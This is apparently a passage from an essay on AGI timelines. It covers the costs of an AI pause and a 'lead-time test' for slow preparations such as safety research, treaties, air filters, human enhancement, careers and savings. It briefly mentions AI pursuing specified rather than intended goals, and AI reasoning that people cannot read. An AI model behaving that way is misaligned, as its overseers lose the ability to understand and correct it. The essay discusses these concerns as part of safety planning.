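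A government could impose a pause on all its companies, but rivals abroad might continue. If the government exempted national security, research might move into secret military projects, with less public oversight and a greater focus on weapons. An agreement between the United States and China would reduce both problems, but each country would still be tempted to cheat. Bostrom suggests that for a short pause, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

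Enforcing the pause for ten years would be much harder because algorithms would keep improving. Governments might also use their inspection powers for other purposes. The pause might also last too long. Leaders who were healthy and not very old would personally gain from waiting, so each new group of leaders might postpone the launch again.

Computing power could also build up during a pause. If companies stopped training larger models but their computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would have about six times as much after two years and about 9,500 times as much after ten. When the pause ended, AI might improve suddenly. Chipmakers would probably slow production if a pause reduced demand, but companies would still want chips to run existing models. A ten-year agreement would therefore have to limit chips as well as training.

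A failed attempt at a pause can also do harm. If governments paused too early and saw no benefit, they might be less willing to pause again when it mattered. People who call for a pause and are ignored could lose credibility, as forecasters do when their predictions fail, though Bostrom thinks such calls could also increase funding for safety research.

### Deliberate delay as a cause of a late singularity

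The singularity could come late because people deliberately slow AI development. Some forecasts leave this out, including the AI Futures Project's estimates from August 2026. Plan A would not be enough by itself, because 2040 is six years too early to count as late. If superintelligence were technically possible in 2030, governments would have to hold it back for 16 years, until 2046. A shorter delay could be enough if the technology was already going to take longer.

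Suppose a forecaster who assumes full speed gives a 35% chance of arrival between 2036 and 2045, and a 25% chance of arrival in 2046 or later, or never. A ten-year delay would move the whole 35% into the late period. If she gives that delay a 20% chance of happening, her chance of a late arrival or none rises to:

0.25 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.32

An extra year would matter much less, because it would move only arrivals that were due in 2045.

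Governments can also delay a singularity without meaning to. Bostrom mentions limits on chip exports, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to dismiss workers. Politicians may adopt these for unrelated reasons, but each would probably slow AI a little.

Rapid AI progress makes an early singularity more likely, but it probably also makes governments more likely to impose a long delay, because visible danger and lost jobs would give voters a reason to demand one.

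## Preparations that need decades

Some preparations for the singularity take so long that they can help only if it comes late. A treaty may need 25 years, and a child born today won't be an experienced scientist until the 2050s. Whether such a project is worth starting depends on how much it would help if it were ready in time, and on how likely that is.

### The lead-time test

Toby Ord hesitated before writing *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. In his essay for Forethought, he estimates that a book has a lead time of about five years between starting it and its main effect. The author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and get it published, and then wait at least another year for it to influence people. Ord puts the chance that transformative AI arrives sooner at 20%, so a book started now keeps 80% of its value. He used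 to think there wasn't time for another book, and now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

The same test works for any project:

expected value = value if ready in time × chance that arrival comes after the lead time

The table shows that chance, as estimated for projects that start now. The LEAP column uses the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, with linear interpolation between the published points. Kokotajlo's column uses his forecast from early 2026, and his organisation has since moved its dates earlier. The three forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions of the event.

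| Lead time | Kokotajlo | Ord | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | about 45% | 80% | 92% |
| 10 years | 24% | 57% | 85% |
| 20 years | 10–24% | 40% | 67% |
| 30 years | under 10% | about a third | 52% |

The LEAP figures make slow projects look more useful than they are, because each includes a 20% chance that AGI comes after 2100 or never. If AGI never comes, preparing for it is useful only if the project has other benefits. The chance that AGI arrives between 2056 and the end of the century is only about 32%.

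Some projects are also useful before they are finished. A training programme halfway through its planned time has already trained people, whereas half a book is worth very little.

### Foundational research on AI safety

Much safety research tests the AI systems that companies sell today. Foundational research covers questions that would apply to any very capable AI, such as how to tell what a system's goals are, or whether it would keep them while redesigning itself. 80,000 Hours (2025) argues that people should work on AI risks now even if AGI is a few decades away, because the problems might take a lot of work to solve.

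In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilles writes that nobody has good reason to think any current idea would produce an aligned AGI. He wants most alignment researchers to be open to ideas that probably won't help for twenty years. A project that takes twenty years has a 40% chance of being ready in time on Ord's forecast and a 67% chance on LEAP's.

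He also explains why such work might get no money even if everybody's forecast were right. Suppose ten funders all correctly believe that AGI will probably arrive within ten years, and each funds the three projects that look best on that assumption. None of the grants goes to work that needs thirty years, although AGI might well take that long. Researchers notice and stop proposing slow projects, so the funders see no good ones to support. To avoid this, each funder would have to consider what the others already fund.

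Slow research on alignment could easily address the wrong kind of AI, since nobody knows how engineers will build AGI in the 2040s. It could also crowd out work on other subjects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* disputes the common view that everything depends on alignment and that aligned AI would solve humanity's other problems. If that view is wrong, people also need time to work on other problems, such as how to stop a small group from using obedient AI to seize power.

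### Fields and trained people

AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage AI, is a recent example of a field built from almost nothing. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by the phrase. According to GovAI, the centre Dafoe founded at Oxford in 2018, one research group started at Yale in 2016 and another at Oxford in 2017. GovAI became independent in 2021. By 2024, according to GovAI, the first authoritative international report on AI risks and the code of practice for the European Union's AI rules had both drawn on its work. Ord says that the field now has hundreds of practitioners and that many governments want their help.

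That is about eight years from the first research group to advice that governments used. A new field with the same lead time would have roughly a 65% chance of being ready in time on Ord's forecast and 88% on LEAP's. But AI governance may have been unusually quick. ChatGPT's release in 2022 suddenly made governments want advice, and a field that nobody came to need would not have been picked as an example. The account of GovAI's influence also comes from GovAI itself.

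Growth can make such projects extremely valuable, but most of the value comes late. Ord and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to charity. After 17 years, more than 10,000 people had joined. If membership had grown steadily from the two founders to 10,000, it would have grown by about 65% a year. At that rate, there would have been only about 110 members after eight years, so a deadline halfway through would have removed nearly all the benefit.

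Movements can also get distracted from growing. The Effective Altruism Forum recently promoted Ord's 2014 essay on timing, first published by the Global Priorities Project, and asked readers whether the movement should have put more of the past decade into growth. One reader replied that the movement still had too few talented and powerful people for the biggest problems, and that it had pulled people and money from projects that were helping it grow several times. A single comment is weak evidence, but the difficulty it describes is real, because people who fear that AGI is close will keep wanting to move staff from recruitment to urgent work.

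### Laws and international bodies

David Wood argues on Transpolitica that governments should start preparing now even if AGI is 20 or 30 years away, because some powerful interests will have to change course. He points out that people knew about the threat of runaway climate change for decades before anyone took significant action.

International agreements on three earlier dangers took between 13 and 27 years. The first atomic bombs exploded in 1945, governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 25 years after the first bombs. Governments set up a scientific panel on climate change in 1988 and signed a framework convention in 1992, but they didn't adopt the Paris Agreement until 2015, 27 years after creating the panel. Agreement on protecting the ozone layer came faster. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases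 in fridges and spray cans could destroy it, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later, in 1987.

An AI treaty that took 25 years would have about a 59% chance of being in time on LEAP's forecast and a little over a third on Ord's. If it took 13 years, the chances would be 80% and about a half. A few companies make the most advanced chips, just as a few made the gases that damaged the ozone layer. But the chemical companies could sell substitutes, while no substitute for superintelligence would offer AI companies the same profits or governments the same power.

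Some early steps have already happened. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio describes the international scientific report he chairs, which involves 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and more than 70 experts. Its role is similar to the climate panel's. Experts from rival countries have also met unofficially, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* finds that their joint statements influenced later official negotiations.

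People need part of the lead time to think of workable arrangements. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recalls how the United States and the Soviet Union proved to each other that they had destroyed nuclear bombers. They sawed the planes in half and left the pieces on the runway, where the other side could see them from the air. He suggests that governments could similarly destroy matching numbers of AI chips. He thinks many people who say that nobody could verify an AI treaty have spent less than a day on the question.

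Such preparation might help even if the singularity comes early. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, three nuclear powers signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. They moved that quickly partly because their diplomats had been negotiating since 1958. If an AI disaster frightened governments into acting, they would benefit from already having a draft treaty and tested inspection methods.

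A treaty can fail or become outdated after it takes effect. India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and then built a bomb. An AI treaty that limited only computing power might not cover a new method that needed very little of it. The Montreal Protocol handles such changes well because its members can tighten limits on the gases it already covers without negotiating a new treaty.

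Moral norms are an alternative to inspections. Ord points out that even without inspectors watching every laboratory, almost nobody clones people, because most researchers don't want to. He would like a similar norm against training AI systems to reason in ways that people can't read. But norms can take even longer to establish than treaties. British women petitioned Parliament for the vote in 1866 and didn't get it on equal terms with men until 1928. A norm among a few thousand AI researchers might spread much faster, especially since Ord thinks companies are already reluctant to give up readable reasoning.

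### Protective technologies

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) recommends it for reducing all sources of existential risk, and counts it among several "robustly positive" actions, along with work on AI safety and governance.

Early preparation works by changing the order in which technologies arrive. If AI helps a terrorist design a virus, fewer people will die in a city that already filters its indoor air than in one that starts fitting filters afterwards. The case for filters also doesn't depend on predicting AI, because they would remove the virus whether a large language model designed it in 2030 or some unknown kind of AI did so in 2050. They would reduce ordinary infections in the meantime.

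The lead time depends on how mature the technology is. Air filters already exist, so owners of important buildings could install them within a few years. Messenger RNA vaccines took thirty years. In 1990, researchers injected messenger RNA into mice and found that their muscles made the protein it encoded, and regulators first authorised a vaccine that used it in December 2020. But once the method was ready, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. A similar thirty-year programme begun now would have about an even chance of being ready before AGI on LEAP's forecast, and would be useful against natural diseases even if AGI never came.

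It is often hard to tell which technologies protect people. Software that finds security flaws helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them. Research on how a virus might evolve could lead to a vaccine or a worse virus. AI might later do some of the design work cheaply, but building factories, running clinical trials and fitting equipment in millions of buildings will still take time.

### Human intelligence enhancement

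Benson-Tilles believes that alignment is too hard for people as they are now, so he wants to produce much more intelligent people. He favours reprogenetics, which means choosing or changing a future child's genes. In an *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for this to help, he argues that alignment lacks creative, careful thought far more than it lacks money. Much more intelligent people might solve the problem or find another way to avoid catastrophe, such as a lasting ban on AGI.

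He considers the method fairly close to technically feasible. IVF has already produced millions of babies, and scientists can learn which genes affect intelligence by studying living people. He thinks the main remaining work is on stem cells. The children would then need at least 15 to 20 years to grow up. A commenter on *New cause area* estimates that an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. If scientists need another five to ten years to perfect the method, the total lead time is about 30 years, ending in 2056.

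LEAP's experts give an 80% chance that AGI comes this century and, if it does, about a 60% chance that it comes by 2056. The chance that the enhanced researchers would be ready first is therefore:

1 − 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.52

That is roughly an even chance. It falls to about a third on Ord's forecast and to less than 10% on Kokotajlo's, whose median is 2030. Benson-Tilles accepts that reprogenetics would be "almost totally useless" if AGI came within 15 years, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it will.

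He also offers a different calculation, about the value of speeding the work up. Suppose enhanced people would otherwise save the world in 50 years, and extra effort lets them do it in 40. The effort makes the difference whenever AGI would have arrived between those dates. If the hazard rate is 5% a year, the chance of that is:

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

At a hazard rate of 10%, it is about 1%. Benson-Tilles says that cutting existential risk by even one percentage point would be very valuable, and that hardly anyone else works on human enhancement. He asks whether readers would rather be the 3,000th person to work on AI safety or the third to work on human enhancement.

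His calculation assumes that AGI would certainly cause a catastrophe if it came first, and that enhanced people would certainly prevent one. If AGI instead carried a 20% risk of catastrophe and enhanced researchers could halve it, the five-point gain would shrink to half a point. Working on enhancement might still be a good use of a few people's time, because so few have tried it.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilles says he would probably switch to it if somebody launched an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he expects adult enhancement to take decades too. Nobody knows which drug, implant or gene therapy would make an adult much more intelligent. Each experiment would probably take months or years, and would produce very little data.

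In the comments under the *FAQ*, one reader objects that society has a terrible record with eugenics. The reader also doubts that many small genetic effects would simply add up, and warns that doctors could need decades to measure the side effects. If doctors had to follow a first group of children for 20 years before offering the method widely, the lead time would rise from 30 years to 50, and the chance of being ready, based on LEAP's forecast, would drop from 52% to about 34%. Other readers worry that parents would feel forced to enhance their children so they could compete.

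Benson-Tilles replies that eugenicists let people in power decide which traits were good, whereas he wants parents to make their own choices. He suggests that an outside auditor could check that nobody pressures parents, and that further research could make the method cheap enough for most families. He also agrees that pushing any trait too far would endanger health. These answers address coercion better than they do unknown side effects. He would also have to overcome the norm against engineering superior people, which Ord praises as evidence that societies can reject a technology they could use.

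Enhancement could create the danger it is meant to prevent. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* quotes Beren Millidge, who thinks that making enhanced people safe would be harder than aligning AI, because we can't assume they would share human values. He expects radical enhancement to arrive only late this century. Vinge listed improvements to the human brain as one route to the singularity, so a very successful enhancement programme might itself start one.

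### How long early work stays useful

A project that finishes early has to stay relevant until AI arrives. Ord notes that nine years ago there were no large language models, and that a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine have happened since. By 2035, he writes, China might have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. By 2050, Americans will have voted in six more presidential elections, and Anthropic, if it still exists, will be 29 years old.

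If AGI arrives late, slow projects have time to finish, but their results may go out of date before it arrives. Suppose a team finishes a plan in 2031 and AGI arrives in 2050. If each year brings a 5% chance of some change that makes the plan irrelevant, the plan has a 38% chance of still being useful. If the yearly chance is 1%, it has an 83% chance. A policy written for a particular president or company probably faces a yearly risk closer to 5%, and a plan for clean air one closer to 1%.

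The rise of deep learning shows which kinds of AI research lasted through one such change. The work that aged worst was mostly knowledge that engineers had written by hand, such as grammar rules for translation, features for recognising images and rules for judging chess positions. During the 2010s, neural networks that learned from large amounts of data replaced much of it. In what he called the bitter lesson, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods which use more computing power beat attempts to build in what people know about a task. Benson-Tilles warns that somebody still has to invent the general methods, and that some people misread the lesson as meaning that only computing power matters.

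General methods and good data have stayed useful. Programmers still train neural networks with backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero played chess without handwritten strategy, but it still searched ahead through possible moves, as older programs had. Researchers released ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, in 2009, three years before a neural network trained on it made deep learning famous.

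Early safety research had similarly mixed results. Ord contrasts Yudkowsky's old picture, in which one program rewrites its own code until it is superintelligent, with today's loop, in which thousands of researchers and AI systems improve AI together. Safety designs for that one program fit present systems poorly, but the worry that a machine might pursue what its makers specified instead of what they wanted still applies.

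Some practical work remained useful because it was general. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do backflips by asking people which of two short clips looked better. Five years later, OpenAI used the same basic method to train ChatGPT. The researchers had tested the method on simulated robots and video games, but it also worked on language models because it needed only outputs that people could compare.

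People adapted better than designs did. AI governance researchers who started before ChatGPT could move on to the questions it raised. Benson-Tilles, by contrast, regrets spending years on the alignment problem when he could have worked on enhancement. This evidence comes from a single change in methods, and successes are easier to find than forgotten failures. But it supports Ord's 2014 advice to favour resources that people can redirect, such as skills and influence, when a threat is far away.

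### Education, careers, savings and public investment

A child born in 2026 will turn 22 in 2048. LEAP's figures give nearly a two-in-three chance that AGI won't have arrived by then, and Ord's give a little under 40%. Parents can do a lot that makes sense either way, although a reader of Ord's essay claims that parents of newborns have no idea how to guide them towards a successful adulthood. A child who can read well, reason with numbers, check an AI's answer and get on with other people will be better off in both cases. Training a ten-year-old for one office job would be risky even if AI stopped improving, since jobs change a great deal in a decade.

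The lead-time test also applies to careers. A doctorate takes about five years, so on Ord's forecast it keeps about 80% of its value, and a student usually learns and publishes something useful along the way. An American surgeon trains for at least 13 years after high school, so someone starting now has about an even chance of qualifying before transformative AI arrives. But AGI as LEAP defines it needn't be able to perform surgery, so surgeons might still have work after it arrives. A career is most exposed to early arrival if the training is long, is useful only once finished, and leads to work done entirely on a computer.

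It would be a mistake for most people to stop saving for retirement because they expect AGI. Consider a 30-year-old who invests $5,000 a year until she is 40 and adds nothing after that. If her investments earn 5% a year after inflation, she will have about $213,000 at 65. If she skips those ten years and AGI comes late, she will have to replace that money from later earnings. If AGI comes early, her savings might matter even more because AI has pushed down her wages. They would be pointless only if everyone became rich or there was a catastrophe, and even then she would have lost only the pleasure of spending the money sooner.

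Governments can prepare for both early and late arrival, because they have enough staff and money to do several things at once. In an interview (Wiblin, 2026), Ord uses the example of a town beside a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten years. The town can't build lava defences in one year, so it needs an evacuation plan now. But if it only plans for evacuation and the volcano stays quiet for a decade, it will have wasted the time it needed to build the defences.

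Emergency preparations for AI might include teams that can respond to a major incident, and unemployment insurance that could cope with sudden job losses. Legislators could set these up within a few years, and both would help in ordinary cyberattacks and recessions. Power lines and vaccine factories take longer to build, but people will probably want them no matter when AGI arrives. A European rival to the American AI companies is a much riskier investment. Ord says there would be no point in trying to build one if only two years remained, but that with ten years it could be the most important thing to do.

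The table puts the main actions in order of lead time. The lead times are rough, and "early" means AGI within five years.

| Action | Lead time | Usefulness if AGI comes early |
|---|---|---|
| Incident teams and better unemployment insurance | 1–3 years | High |
| Air filters in important buildings | 1–5 years | High where installed |
| A book | 5 years | Almost none if unfinished |
| A doctorate | 5 years | Some, from skills and early papers |
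| A new research field | 8–10 years | Some, from the first people trained |
| A European rival to American AI companies | 10 years | Very low |
| An international treaty | 13–27 years | Low, unless a crisis makes governments use the drafts |
| Foundational safety research | 20 years | Low, unless general methods come early |
| A new kind of vaccine | Up to 30 years | Low |
| Human enhancement before birth | 30 years or more | Almost none |
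| Retirement savings at age 30 | 35 years | Anywhere from none to very high |
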